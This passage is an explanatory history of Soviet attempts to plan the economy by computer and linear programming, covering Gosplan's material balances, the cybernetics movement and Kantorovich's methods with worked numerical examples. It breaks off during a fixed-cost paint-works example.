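# Why Soviet Hopes of Running the Economy by Computer Failed, and What the Failure Teaches about Optimisation at Scale

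## What did Soviet planners expect computers to do?

From the late 1920s until its last years, the Soviet Union ran its economy by central plan. The state owned nearly all factories, mines and railways, and officials, rather than buyers and sellers, decided what each should produce and who should receive it. From the mid-1950s, a number of Soviet mathematicians, engineers and economists argued that computers and new mathematics could do this work far better than officials with paper forms and desk calculators. Some wanted a national computer network to collect economic data and help direct production. Others wanted to compute the plan itself by optimisation, a calculation that finds the best of all the plans the country could carry out. The mathematics worked in single factories and on transport problems, but nobody carried out an optimal plan for the whole economy, and the government never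 built the network.

### Planning without computers

Gosplan, the State Planning Committee founded in 1921, drew up the national plans. The ministries below it each ran a branch of the economy, such as coal or chemicals, and oversaw the enterprises (the factories, mines and other production units that received annual targets). The Central Statistical Administration, or TsSU, collected the enterprises' reports and published the official figures. The Politburo, the inner leadership of the Communist Party, decided basic policy.

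Kushnirsky, who worked for almost fourteen years at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine, described the yearly planning routine in *Soviet Planning*. In the first quarter Gosplan worked out control figures, which were rough output targets with limits on labour, wages and materials. The ministries split these among their enterprises. Over the next two quarters the enterprises filled in the detail and sent drafts back up, and Gosplan combined the drafts into a plan for the leadership to approve. The final targets then went down to the enterprises, and could differ considerably from what they had proposed. Kushnirsky counted this as one and a half iterations, because the figures went down, up and down again, and the enterprises had no second chance to reply.

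Everyone bargained over the plan. Enterprises wanted low output targets and generous limits on inputs, partly because an easy plan brought bigger bonuses and partly because managers had learned that supplies came late or fell short. Gosplan wanted the reverse, and its staff distrusted the managers' figures because they understood the managers' motives. The ministries pressed their enterprises for more, but they also answered to Gosplan for the results, so they usually took the enterprises' side when negotiating with it. Towards the end of the process, ministers and their staff came to Gosplan day after day with charts and tables to ask for more resources. Gosplan kept a reserve for these requests, but it was never large enough to satisfy everybody.

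A five-year plan took much longer. Safronov (2021), in *Практики работы Госплана СССР в брежневский период* ("Working practices of Gosplan in the Brezhnev period"), reconstructed the making of the 1971–1975 plan from Gosplan's archive and interviews with Vladimir Kossov, a deputry head of its summary department. Work began in December 1967. The ministries received an outline only in April 1970 and replied that autumn. The plan became law on 26 November 1971, when the first of its five years was nearly over. The full document was a stack a metre and a half high. For the annual plans, too, clerks had to cut the tables into strips and post each recipient a set. By Kossov's account, this took more than three weeks, and enterprises worked through most of January without knowing their targets for the year.

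### A balance that does not close

The planners' main tool for making the parts of a plan agree was the material balance, a table for one product that sets its planned sources against its planned uses. They calculated most of the uses from norms. A norm is the official quantity of an input allowed per unit of output, so a planner who knows how many machines the country is to build, and how much steel the norm allows for each, can work out the steel that machine-building needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the steel balance for next year looks like this:

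| Sources of steel | Million tonnes | Uses of steel | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | Machine-building | 60 |
| Imports | 3 | Construction | 40 |
| Taken from stocks | 2 | Exports | 10 |
| **Total** | **105** | **Total** | **110** |

Suppose the plan is 5 million tonnes short of steel, and planners order that much more from the steelworks. Steelmaking uses coal and electricity. If each tonne of steel takes 0.8 tonnes of coal directly, and another 0.2 tonnes burned in power stations to supply the electricity, the extra steel requires 5 million tonnes of coal that the plan does not provide for. The coal ministry then has to raise its target as well. Mines in turn use steel for rails, supports and machinery. At a norm of 10 kilograms per tonne of coal, the extra coal takes 50,000 tonnes of steel, so the plan is short of steel again. A second round of corrections adds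 another 50,000 tonnes of coal and 500 tonnes of steel.

With two products, each round of corrections is a hundred times smaller than the last, and a clerk could finish the job in an afternoon. In a real economy the extra coal also needs railway wagons, the wagons need steel and timber, and each correction goes to a different department, which then has its own corrections to pass on. Cutting steel allocations instead also leads to further corrections. If machine-building gets 55 million tonnes instead of 60, it must, at unchanged norms, build a twelfth fewer machines, some of which are already counted in the balances of mines and farms. A planner can also balance the table at once by lowering the norm, which tells machine-builders to use a twelfth less steel per machine whether or not their factories can do it.

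Gosplan faced this difficulty in March 1971. Safronov found that its departments had drawn up 235 balances for the new five-year plan, and that a number of important items would not balance. Gosplan told the ministries, through the Council of Ministers, to accept higher commitments and send in revised plans by 10 May, rather than recalculating the whole set. Kossov recalled that when raw materials fell short, planners also assigned the whole shortage to the most important factories in the branch, because the leadership was more likely to spend foreign currency on rescuing those.

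The number of balances grew as the centre took over more of the distribution of goods. Kushnirsky reported about 400 for the 1981–1985 plan and more than 2,000 for the 1981 annual plan. Kossov remembered about 1,000 at Gosplan and another 10,000 at Gossnab, the state supply committee. Even so, the planners' direct calculations in physical units covered only about 40 per cent of products. A line such as "coal" or "rolled metal" also combined many grades that customers could not substitute for one another.

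Computers seemed to offer planners two kinds of help. They might work through the chain of corrections in hours, leaving time for more than one and a half iterations. They might also compare consistent plans and pick the best. A plan is consistent when its balances close, meaning that every input has a source, but many other sets of targets might also balance, and some might yield more.

### From pseudo-science to Party Programme

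Enthusiasts for computers in planning often called their field cybernetics, the study of control and communication by feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched the subject with a book in 1948. A thermostat, for example, uses feedback when it measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off.

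The Soviet press at first treated cybernetics as an American fraud. In May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, ridiculed the American fascination with "thinking machines". According to Nautilus, his targets included the idea of using computers to process economic information. In 1954 a philosophical dictionary still called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". The campaign's influence is open to dispute. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, found no direct evidence that Stalin took part in it and regarded it as routine anti-American polemic. Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* ("On the history of cybernetics in the USSR"), proposes revising the accepted view that Soviet philosophers persecuted the subject.

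The change of course began with Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer who in 1952 found a copy of Wiener's book in the closed library of a secret design bureau. Kitov drafted an article defending it and brought in his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, and then Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician whose senior post in the atomic programme gave the text some protection. The journal *Voprosy filosofii* ("Questions of Philosophy") agreed to print it if the Party consented. According to Peters, Party officials accepted that the line on cybernetics had to change, but not overnight, and advised the authors to give public talks first. Lyapunov and Kitov lectured through 1953 and 1954, and the article came out in 1955. It appeared beside a second defence by Ernest Kolman, a philosopher with a long record of attacking scientists for ideological errors. Kolman had argued in a lecture the year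 before that cybernetics was unlikely to be nonsense if capitalists spent so much money on it.

*Základní rysy kybernetiky* (Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, 1956), the Czech translation of a 1955 article, divides cybernetics into the theory of information, the theory of computers as self-organising logical processes, and the theory of automatic control. Its basic diagram shows a regulator sending control signals to an object, which returns feedback about its actual state. The regulator turns this feedback into new control signals. Small amounts of energy, carrying information, thereby control large ones. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov had machines and nervous systems in mind, but a reader at Gosplan could easily see planners as the regulator and enterprises as the object, with targets going out and statistical reports coming back.

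Official support followed within a few years. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer. That same year, a Soviet medical encyclopaedia included an entry, titled *Cybernetics* in its American translation (Shreyder, 1960), that defined the subject as the science of the general laws of control processes. In October 1961 the Twenty-Second Party Congress adopted a new Party Programme under which cybernetics and computers were to be widely used in industry, planning, accounting, statistics and management.

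### The promises

The boldest figure came earlier, and from outside cybernetics. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, had published a method for what is now called linear programming: finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the limits on the choices are also linear. In July 1954 Sergei Vallander, vice-rector of Leningrad University, wrote to the head of government, Georgy Malenkov, to recommend it. He promised that Kantorovich's methods would raise national output by at least 50 to 70 per cent (Boldyrev and Düppe, 2020, *Programming the USSR*). The Party Congress of 1939 had expected growth of 25 per cent from reorganising labour. No branch of the economy had yet tried planning in this way, and Vallander was petitioning for a committee to evaluate the methods, so his figure is best read as an advocate's forecast.

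Kitov's promises were more about information than output. In his 1961 essay *Кибернетика и управление народным хозяйством* ("Cybernetics and the management of the national economy"), he described the whole economy as a complex cybernetic system of a huge number of linked control loops. He wrote that several million people did accounting and administrative work in the state apparatus, mostly by hand, and that no increase in their number would now be enough to manage the economy effectively. He proposed a single state network of large computing centres. At first, couriers would carry data to and from the centres. Later, automatic lines would connect the centres to enterprises and offices, and finally to one another. He wanted to start with statistics, supply, the State Bank and transport, where there was a great deal of work but it followed fixed rules.

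Kitov reported that computers abroad had cut administrative staff by 80 to 90 per cent in some cases. He expected a far greater effect in the Soviet Union, reasoning that capitalist countries could automate only separate pieces of their economies, while a socialist state could automate the whole. The foreign savings were weak evidence for this, because needing fewer clerks for payrolls, stock records and invoices is little guide to how much more steel or cloth an economy would produce. Kitov also blamed many supply problems on slow and clumsy organisation. Faster paperwork would help where he was right, but it would not have supplied the 5 million tonnes missing from the steel balance above.

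Kitov was more cautious in the body of the essay than in its slogans. He admitted that even modern computers could not handle a single detailed balance for the entire country, since it would involve millions of indicators and billions of pieces of data. He instead proposed a hierarchy of models, with each branch or region having its own and passing only summary figures upwards. To decide how much to centralise, he ruled out central control where the situation would change beyond repair before information could reach the centre and orders return, and local control where the local unit lacked the information to run steadily on its own. He also warned that preparing a single type of economic problem for the machine took a year and a half to two years on average.

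Public statements omitted most of these qualifications. In October 1961, in time for the Party Congress, Berg's council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, a collection on applications of computers in fields from biology to transport. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the collection proposed computing centres all over the country to process economic data and suggest ways of optimising the economy. Newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism". Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) quotes Berg in 1962 promising that such machines "will solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control."

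Some readers in Washington believed it. The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and on 15 October 1962 its head, John Ford, briefed Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's home, until news of Soviet missiles in Cuba broke up the meeting. Five days later Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to the president, wrote to Robert Kennedy that by 1970 self-teaching computers might control whole complexes of industries in the Soviet Union. If America went on neglecting cybernetics, he concluded, "we are finished". Peters suggests that the missile crisis calmed the alarm. Judging by the correspondence in Baltic Worlds, the alarm faded more slowly, since President Kennedy asked for an expert panel after the crisis had passed, and the panel met several times in 1963. Jerome Wiesner, the presidential science adviser who gathered the panel, thought the idea of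 a "cybernetics gap" was "ridiculous in the extreme".

Wiesner was much closer to the truth. A 1964 CIA report described technical plans for the Moscow centre of an automated economic information system, on a site already selected. The analysts had mistaken the enthusiasts' articles for government policy. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute (TsEMI), which the government had founded in Moscow in 1963 to develop such a system, had no building or computer at the time, and its staff shared a few rooms.

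### Two camps and their sceptics

The enthusiasts wanted different things. The cyberneticians, as this report calls them, wanted a national computer network to collect data and direct the economy. They included Kitov and later Viktor Glushkov in Kiev. The optimal planners, such as Kantorovich and in time the staff of TsEMI, wanted plans and prices derived from mathematical optimisation.

The steel shortage shows how they differed. A cybernetician would have wanted Gosplan to learn of the missing 5 million tonnes within days and trace every consequence through the other balances before sending out the targets. An optimal planner would have first asked which use of steel to cut. Answering that requires a common measure of what a tonne is worth in machine-building, construction and export. Kantorovich's method supplies one, the shadow price, which is the gain in the plan's objective from one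 more unit of a scarce resource. Optimal planning therefore led directly to price reform, which Kantorovich called for in his 1959 book. Kitov also wanted a scientifically grounded price system eventually, but he advised model-builders to work mainly in physical quantities so that their results would depend as little as possible on existing prices.

In practice the two groups overlapped. Kitov's 1961 essay praised linear programming as the most widely used method for problems of this kind. He and Glushkov were among more than 600 people at the April 1960 conference on mathematics in economics, which Kantorovich helped to organise. Universities taught optimal planning as "economic cybernetics", a label that by then helped work gain acceptance. Still, Boldyrev and Düppe note that after Kantorovich moved to Novosibirsk, his group worked closely with the local computing centre but less so with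 Lyapunov's cybernetics department.

The people who made the plans were doubtful from the beginning. Kantorovich recalled that when he presented his ideas at Gosplan in 1943, the statistician Boris Yastremskii objected that the man who talked about an optimum was "the fascist Pareto" (the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto). In 1944 Vladimir Starovsky, the head of the statistical administration, wrote to Kantorovich that Gosplan could make no practical use of his suggestions. Ten years later Vallander's letter went to Starovsky and Gennady Sorokin, an economist at Gosplan, and they turned it down as well.

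The two officials replied that Kantorovich's valuations depended partly on the scarcity of machines and materials, whereas Marxist theory held that labour alone creates value. They also objected that his method needed too much information and an impossible amount of computation. The doctrinal objection had force only inside Soviet ideology, and Kantorovich spent years choosing terms that would get round it. The practical objection was serious, and Kitov himself in effect conceded a good part of it when he referred to millions of indicators and billions of data. The officials still accepted the mathematics for planning transport and for cutting materials with less waste, provided that it stayed at the local and industrial level.

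Later planners were milder but hardly more hopeful. Kossov, who dealt with the developers of Gosplan's own computer system, told Safronov that he enjoyed solving particular problems of automation but never thought much of the grand concept. The Politburo had already taken the main decisions, and optimisation could only be used to look for the best way to carry them out. Kushnirsky partly blamed the mathematicians, who in his view oversold their models and applied simulation results directly to a real economy. Gosplan's staff would agree to an experiment, learn the technique and then see how far the results fell short of what had been promised. The planning authorities still supported computerisation because they expected it to provide some data banks and machines to process part of the paperwork.

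## What could linear programming do, and where did it work?

Kantorovich's method began in 1938, when engineers from the Plywood Trust's laboratory in Leningrad asked him how to divide work among eight machines that peeled logs into veneer. According to the Computer Museum's *Leonid Vitalyevich Kantorovich*, plywood mattered at the time partly because aircraft builders used it. Each machine could peel five kinds of wood, at rates that differed from machine to machine. The trust needed the five kinds to make up 10, 12, 28, 36 and 14 per cent of output, and the engineers wanted as much veneer as possible in that mix.

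There is always a best plan that uses no more than 12 of the 40 possible pairings of machine and wood. In principle, a mathematician could find it by comparing all such plans, but Kantorovich reckoned that this would mean solving about a billion systems of equations. He avoided this by giving each kind of wood a multiplier, a number for its worth relative to the others. Once he had the right five multipliers, he could work out the machine times almost at once. He estimated that solving the problem by hand would take five or six hours, and checking the answer 10 to 15 minutes.

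On paper, the new schedule gave 5 per cent more veneer than one in which every machine divided its work in the proportions of the mix. It kept four of the eight machines on one kind of wood all day. The gain was modest because the machines were rather alike. According to *Экономико-математические исследования 1930–1950-х годов* ("Economic and mathematical research of the 1930s to 1950s"), a chapter in a Russian history of the field, the literature contains no account of what became of the calculations. Mark Gavurin, a young member of Kantorovich's group, recalled only that the trust received them and was quite satisfied. This evidence does not support popular accounts that present the gain as a rise in the trust's productivity.

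Kantorovich soon noticed that many other industrial questions had the same form. In 1939 Leningrad University printed a thousand copies of his booklet, which came out in English two decades later as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960). It covers machine scheduling, scrap, oil refining, fuel, building materials, crops and freight. In one example, three excavators have to move 20,000 cubic metres of each of three kinds of earth. The best allocation takes 282 hours, while a poor one takes 322. Every excavator is busy and meets its hourly norm even under the poor allocation, so the usual indicators would not show the 40 wasted hours.

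### The general problem and its dual

In modern notation, a linear programme is the problem:

maximise **c·x** subject to **Ax ≤ b** and **x ≥ 0**

The list x holds the amounts to be chosen, such as the hours each machine spends on each product. The list c holds what one unit of each activity adds to the objective, and b holds the available resources. Each row of the table A gives how much of one resource a unit of each activity uses. Output and resource use are proportional to activity, so twice the hours yield twice the output and use twice the material. Ellman (2022), in *Leonid Kantorovich*, accordingly describes linear programming as a way to allocate resources efficiently under constant returns to scale. The method does not quite fit a machine that needs an hour's resetting between products, or a plant whose unit costs fall as it grows.

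Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual:

minimise **b·y** subject to **Aᵀy ≥ c** and **y ≥ 0**

The list y puts a price on each resource, and Aᵀ is the table A with its rows and columns exchanged. The first condition requires prices high enough that no activity adds more to the objective than the resources it uses are worth. Then c·x ≤ y·Ax ≤ b·y for any workable plan x and any such prices y, so no plan can achieve more than the total value of the resources. A plan that achieves exactly that value is optimal, and anyone can confirm this by multiplying and adding. When a best plan exists, there are always prices, called shadow prices, at which the total value of the resources equals what the plan achieves.

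Kantorovich did not write the problem in this form, and he designed his method for three families of problems rather than for every linear programme (Uchoa and Sadykov, 2024, *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*). The American mathematician George Dantzig, who knew nothing of Kantorovich's work, produced the first fully general method in 1947. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Kantorovich, nevertheless recognised all the problems in Kantorovich's booklet as linear programmes (Koopmans, 1960, *A Note About Kantorovich's Paper*).

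### Two machines and two parts

A small example shows how the prices work. In one shift, machine A can make 20 of part 1 or 40 of part 2, and machine B can make 30 of either. Each machine can divide its shift between the two parts. The factory sells the parts only in pairs, one of each, and wants to make as many pairs as possible.

The obvious plan is for each machine to make equal numbers of both parts. Machine A spends two thirds of its shift on part 1 and makes 13.3 of each part. Machine B splits its shift evenly and makes 15 of each. Together they make 28.3 pairs.

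A better plan starts from what each machine gives up. On A, making one of part 1 costs two of part 2, but on B it costs only one, so B should make part 1. If B does nothing else and A makes only part 2, the factory has 30 of the first and 40 of the second, with ten left over. A should therefore spend some of its time on part 1 as well. Call that fraction of its shift *a*. The numbers match when

30 + 20*a* = 40(1 − *a*)

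which gives *a* = 1/6 and 33.3 pairs, almost 18 per cent more from the same machines.

| Plan | A, part 1 | A, part 2 | B, part 1 | B, part 2 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers on each machine | 13.3 | 13.3 | 15 | 15 | 28.3 |
| Optimum | 3.3 | 33.3 | 30 | 0 | 33.3 |

If we measure value in pairs, the prices of the two parts, p₁ and p₂, must add up to 1, because one of each makes a pair. Machine A works on both parts, so a shift of its time must produce the same value on either. Otherwise, moving time to the more valuable use would raise output. So 20p₁ = 40p₂, and the shadow prices are 2/3 for part 1 and 1/3 for part 2. We can check the first price by supposing that the factory receives one extra part 1 from outside. The equation becomes 31 + 20*a* = 40(1 − *a*), A's time on part 1 falls to 0.15 of a shift, and output rises to 34, a gain of two thirds of a pair.

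The machines' time has a price too. A shift of A earns 13.3 whether it makes part 1 (20 × 2/3) or part 2 (40 × 1/3). A shift of B earns 20 from part 1 (30 × 2/3) but only 10 from part 2. The two shifts are therefore worth 13.3 and 20, which sum to 33.3, the output of the plan. This proves that the plan is the best one. No schedule can earn more than 33.3 at these prices, and each complete pair is worth 1, so no schedule can make more than 33.3 pairs.

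Kantorovich found such prices by repeatedly correcting a first guess. If both parts start at a price of 1/2, machine A earns more from part 2, and machine B earns the same from either. Even if B makes only part 1, the machines produce 30 of part 1 and 40 of part 2. Part 1 is short, so its price must rise relative to part 2 until A earns as much from part 1 as from part 2. This happens when part 1 is worth twice as much, and A can then divide its time so that the machines make equal numbers of both parts.

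A foreman in charge of B would choose part 1 from the two part prices alone. A foreman in charge of A could not choose this way, because A's output is worth the same whichever part it makes, so somebody would still have to tell him to spend one sixth of the shift on part 1. The prices also hold only for limited changes. Extra time on B is worth 20 pairs a shift for the first third of a shift. By then A is making only part 2, so any further time on B has to be split between the parts and is worth only 15 pairs a shift. A whole second machine B would therefore add 16.7 pairs rather than 20. Kantorovich likewise noted that in his own machine example, adding a lathe or an automatic machine could change the ratio between the multipliers.

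### Cutting wood and metal

The same reasoning applies to waste. One of the booklet's examples asks for 100 sets of boards, each with one piece of 2.9 metres, one of 2.1 and one of 1.5, cut from boards of 7.4 metres. The simplest way is to cut one set from each board and throw away the last 0.9 metres. That takes 100 boards. Kantorovich's solution takes 90:

| Pieces cut from one board | Left over per board | Boards cut this way |
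|---|---|---|
| One of 2.9 m, three of 1.5 m | None | 30 |
| Two of 2.9 m, one of 1.5 m | 0.1 m | 10 |
| One of 2.9 m, two of 2.1 m | 0.3 m | 50 |

The first pattern wastes nothing, but it yields no 2.1-metre pieces, so a workshop can't use it alone. The best mix of patterns cuts scrap from 90 metres to 16, or 2.4 per cent of the wood.

With only six useful patterns, a person can list them all. A real workshop may have far too many to list, but shadow prices make a full list unnecessary. In this example the three lengths are worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of a board. A new pattern can improve the plan only if its pieces are together worth more than one whole board. None is, so the plan is optimal. The simple pattern of one set per board does worse because its pieces are worth only 0.9 of a board. Uchoa and Sadykov found the complete procedure, now called column generation, in a 1951 book by Kantorovich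 and his younger colleague Viktor Zalgaller. Western textbooks usually trace it to American work of 1958 to 1963. The two men had no computer, and St. Petersburg State University's *Calculation of rational stock cutting* suggests that this may have pushed them towards the method.

Factory trials came after the war. A graduate student, G. M. Khesin, had begun calculating the best way to saw logs in 1940, but he was killed at the front. When Zalgaller returned from the war, he took over the problem, which involved 14 classes of log, 70 types of board and 12,000 possible saw settings. In 1948 and 1949 he worked out cutting plans for steel sheet at the Egorov railway-carriage works in Leningrad. Gennady Rubinshtein did similar work at the city's Kirov works, and Yakov Gerchuk, an economist in exile in the Altai, tried to introduce the methods at a tractor factory there. In their 1951 book Kantorovich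 and Zalgaller put the saving at 2 to 5 per cent for materials cut by length, compared with what factories had actually been using. That baseline makes the figure better evidence than the plywood one, although the men who reported it had also invented the method. Ellman writes that the carriage works used their results for many years and saved a considerable amount of metal.

### The carriage works and its scrap

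The saving got the carriage works into trouble because wasting less sheet left it with less scrap to deliver. Steel mills melted down scrap to make new steel, so the state set factories targets for delivering scrap as well as for making goods. The Russian history, relying on a 1973 study by Lurie and Nit, reports that the first trials of optimal cutting left enterprises short of their scrap targets, and that the shortfall affected the work of several metallurgical plants.

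According to Ellman, the steel plants complained, and the Leningrad regional Party headquarters summoned Kantorovich and accused him of complicity in economic sabotage. He escaped harm because of his military work, which included calculations for the atomic bomb. Ellman's account rests largely on interviews that students recorded with Kantorovich's colleagues in 2011, some sixty years later, so the details may have become more dramatic with retelling.

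The best-known version of the story has weaker support. According to NeMoskva, a news site, the works raised the share of metal it used by 4 per cent in 1949 and nearly lost its bonus because it missed the scrap target. Officials then demanded another 4 per cent the following year, which would have meant using 101 per cent of the metal, and Kantorovich had to supply a paper from the Academy of Sciences saying this was impossible. Scientific Russia, another popular site, also reports the missed scrap target and the demand to beat an optimal result. The scrap target is well enough attested, but the threatened bonus and the 101 per cent are best taken as anecdote.

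Even the well-attested part shows that the calculation did not cover the targets each plant had to meet. Zalgaller's problem was to cut a given set of parts from as little sheet as possible. Saving a tonne of good sheet would normally be worth losing a tonne of scrap, since the mills wanted the scrap to make steel. But the carriage works had a target for scrap deliveries and the mills had one for output, and the planners above them, who were responsible for these targets, had not adjusted either to the new way of cutting.

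Kantorovich had underestimated this difficulty. In 1939 he dismissed as inessential the objection that existing procedures for approving plans and allocating materials might block his method. He was sure people would change the procedures once they recognised the benefit to the economy. By the end of his life he was less certain. According to a colleague's recollection in Ellman's source, he wondered in his last interview whether his models needed "not the socialist person but the communist person", meaning someone who put society's interests above their own.

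### Freight and taxi fares

Soviet planners had looked for the cheapest way to route freight well before Kantorovich. In 1930 A. N. Tolstoi published a method for matching suppliers with customers so that goods travelled the fewest kilometres. His method gave exact answers when there were only two points of origin or two destinations. The same volume also contained plans for moving refined sugar, salt, galoshes and matches across the whole country.

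An invented example shows how supplying a town from the nearest mine can increase the total distance coal travels. Mine 1, Town 1, Mine 2 and Town 2 lie in that order along a railway line, separated by 200, 100 and 300 kilometres. Each mine has ten wagons of coal and each town needs ten. Mine 2 is closer to Town 1, but if it sends its coal there, Mine 1 has to supply Town 2, 600 kilometres away. The wagons then travel 7,000 kilometres in all, and loads of identical coal pass each other between Town 1 and Mine 2. If each mine instead supplies the next town along the line, the total is 5,000 kilometres.

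In 1940 Kantorovich and Gavurin worked out a general solution that gives the goods a price at each place. Under the best plan, the price rises by exactly the cost of transport along every route in use, and it never rises by more than the cost of transport between any supplier and customer. The journal *Railway Transport* did not print their article, which Kantorovich blamed on fear of mathematics, and a much shortened version came out only in 1949. An abstract version had appeared in 1942. When an American journal published a translation of the 1942 paper as *On the Translocation of Masses* (Kantorovitch, 1958), the mathematician Abraham Charnes commented that it contained no effective way of computing a solution. The 1949 article did include a method, and Koopmans noted that it applied the models to sections of the Russian railway network.

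According to the Russian history, Tolstoi's approach went unused in practice because there was no general algorithm or computing equipment, and economists distrusted mathematics. The railways also planned their work in tonne-kilometres, the weight of freight multiplied by the distance it travels, so the better routing in the coal example would have cut their recorded work by two sevenths. The history gives most weight to the politics of the 1930s, when the authorities branded specialists as wreckers for arguing that the tracks had a maximum safe capacity. In 1957, the American economist Raymond Powell asked Kantorovich how far his ideas had been put into practice. Kantorovich knew of some uses within single plants but talked only about his freight proposals, and he shrugged when pressed on the extent of the applications (Boldyrev and Düppe). Demand came later, when newly discovered oil created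 a need for calculations about pipelines and railways.

Taxi fares posed a similar problem on a smaller scale. Drivers often stood idle but refused short trips. According to NeMoskva, Kantorovich proposed a fixed charge for picking up a passenger and a lower rate per kilometre. Suppose a driver takes five minutes to reach each passenger and one minute to drive each kilometre. At 10 kopecks a kilometre, a two-kilometre trip earns 20 kopecks in seven minutes and a ten-kilometre trip earns 100 kopecks in fifteen, more than twice as much per minute. With a 30-kopeck pick-up charge and 6 kopecks a kilometre, both trips earn 6 kopecks a minute. Like machine A, the driver then earns the same from either job, and so has no reason to refuse the short trip. Ellman also counts a method for setting urban transport fares among Kantorovich's achievements. Neither account gives figures for the effect on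 taxi service, so the case only illustrates the reasoning.

### Scheduling steel orders

The steel industry had by far the largest of these problems. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said 2016), drawing on Ellman's 1973 book *Planning Problems in the USSR*, describes about 60,000 customers ordering 10,000 kinds of product from 500 producers. Pipes alone came in thousands of lengths, shapes and compositions. Planners working by hand lumped these into a few broad classes and set targets in tonnes. Mills could meet such targets most easily with thick pipes, so thin ones were always scarce.

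Apart from its size, the problem resembles the two-machine example, with mills in place of machines and types of pipe in place of parts. Each mill is better at some products than at others, and the aim is to fill all orders at the lowest cost. If the schedule must also account for the distance from mill to customer, the problem includes a freight problem with many goods. There are 5 million possible pairings of producer and product, compared with 40 at the Plywood Trust.

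The supply committee Gossnab commissioned an automated management system for the steel industry, which often appears in lists of Kantorovich's successes. Said counts steel among the areas where the optimal planners had some success, though he calls their gains in efficiency modest. Boldyrev and Düppe find it unclear whether anyone used the programming model satisfactorily or whether it did much for productivity, and for the difficulty of the task they cite the same book by Ellman that Said used. Kantorovich later complained to the president of the Academy of Sciences that the number of industries making and using such calculations had halved between the 1976–1980 plan and the next. His complaint implies that some industries had used them in earnest and that many gave them up, but it does not show what happened in steel. A computer that sorted thousands of orders correctly could have been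 useful even if its schedule was far from optimal, so an installed system is weak evidence that the optimisation worked.

### What the successes had in common

The best-supported successes were in cutting materials, where a single management controlled both the material and the saws. At the carriage works, the difficulties began with scrap that had left the works and was no longer under the management's control. The plywood problem also fell within one organisation and involved only five products. Steel involved 10,000 products and hundreds of producers, and there is much less evidence of success there.

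The inputs were also easy to measure. Anyone can check the length of a board or the hourly output of a peeling machine, and Kantorovich argued that any properly run enterprise already needed such figures to set norms and wages. He admitted that other data, such as expected crop yields, were only approximate, but he thought the errors would matter little over many decisions. One large egg may be rotten, he wrote, but a person who picks the 500 largest from a box of 1,000 will hardly go wrong. This is a fair defence when the errors are accidental, but it does not cover figures distorted by people who gain from doing so.

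Finally, the people involved agreed on the goal. The Plywood Trust wanted more veneer in a fixed mix, and the carriage works wanted the same parts from less steel. The railways had a single owner and knew the distances to the kilometre, but they based their plans on tonne-kilometres, which fell when a plan reduced haulage. In the cement industry, Said reports, the optimal planners' calculations showed that some plants should close because they were inefficient or too far from their customers, but officials kept them open for political reasons.

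## Could a method that worked in a factory plan a country?

### Choosing what to maximise

A linear programme needs an objective function, the quantity it is to maximise or minimise. The Plywood Trust could state its objective, which was to produce as much veneer as possible in a fixed mix. A firm that sells its products can usually maximise profit. It can decide whether to make one fewer towel and three more nappies by comparing what it would earn either way. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who calls himself a market socialist, points out in his notes *Planned Economies* (2021) that a money economy gives firms this objective, while the planners of a whole economy have to devise their own.

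National planners would need an objective that weighs every product against every other. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) explains why national profit cannot serve as that objective. Planners set the prices of consumer goods, which in turn determine the value of the inputs, so they could raise total profit just by setting higher prices. Money is also a claim on things that other people make, and an economy as a whole gains nothing by accumulating claims on itself.

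In his 1959 book, Kantorovich got round the problem by maximising the output of a "given assortment", meaning goods in proportions that the planners had fixed beforehand. If the assortment has three nappies to every towel, the calculation maximises the number of such sets, and nobody has to say how many nappies a towel is worth. The pairs of parts in the two-machine example were an assortment of this kind.

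A factory that assembles the parts needs them in pairs, but households don't need towels and nappies in a fixed ratio. If cotton runs short and a towel comes to cost as much as ten nappies, the plan will still require one towel for every three nappies, even if most families would gladly do without the towel. The shadow prices will show that towels have become expensive to make, but the programme takes no account of whether people still want them at that cost. Shalizi replies to Kantorovich that the device only moves the decision. Planners who no longer choose weights must choose proportions, which express the same judgement about what matters.

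Nobody could make that judgement for every good. The list would have to distinguish sizes, qualities, places and dates, and nobody, not even a dictator, has real preferences over all of it. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would have to fill in the details, and would again be choosing between people's wants. Shalizi admits that he cannot prove the problem insoluble. He also notes that markets weight wants too, because a want counts in a market only as far as somebody can pay for it.

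### Half a factory

Planners can relax the proportionality between inputs and output that linear programming assumes, but only a little. The efficient methods still need convexity, which means that if two plans are possible, any blend of them must be possible too. A mill that can make either 10,000 nappies and 2,000 towels or 2,000 nappies and 10,000 towels should also be able to make 6,000 of each. Costs that rise as output grows do not break this rule, but fixed costs do. Shalizi's example is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew, fuel and a runway however few passengers it carries. An even blend of a plan with the flight and a plan without it would require half a flight, which is impossible.

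An invented case shows the damage this can do. Two towns each need 50 tonnes of paint a year. A paintworks can make up to 100 tonnes a year, and costs 60 a year to keep open plus 1 for each tonne it makes. Carrying paint from one town to the other costs 0.5 a tonne.

| Plan | Keeping works open | Making paint | Transport | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works in each town | 120 | 100 | 0 | 220 |
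| One works for both towns | 60 | 100 | 25 | 185 |
| Half a works in each town | 60 | 100 | 0 | 160 |

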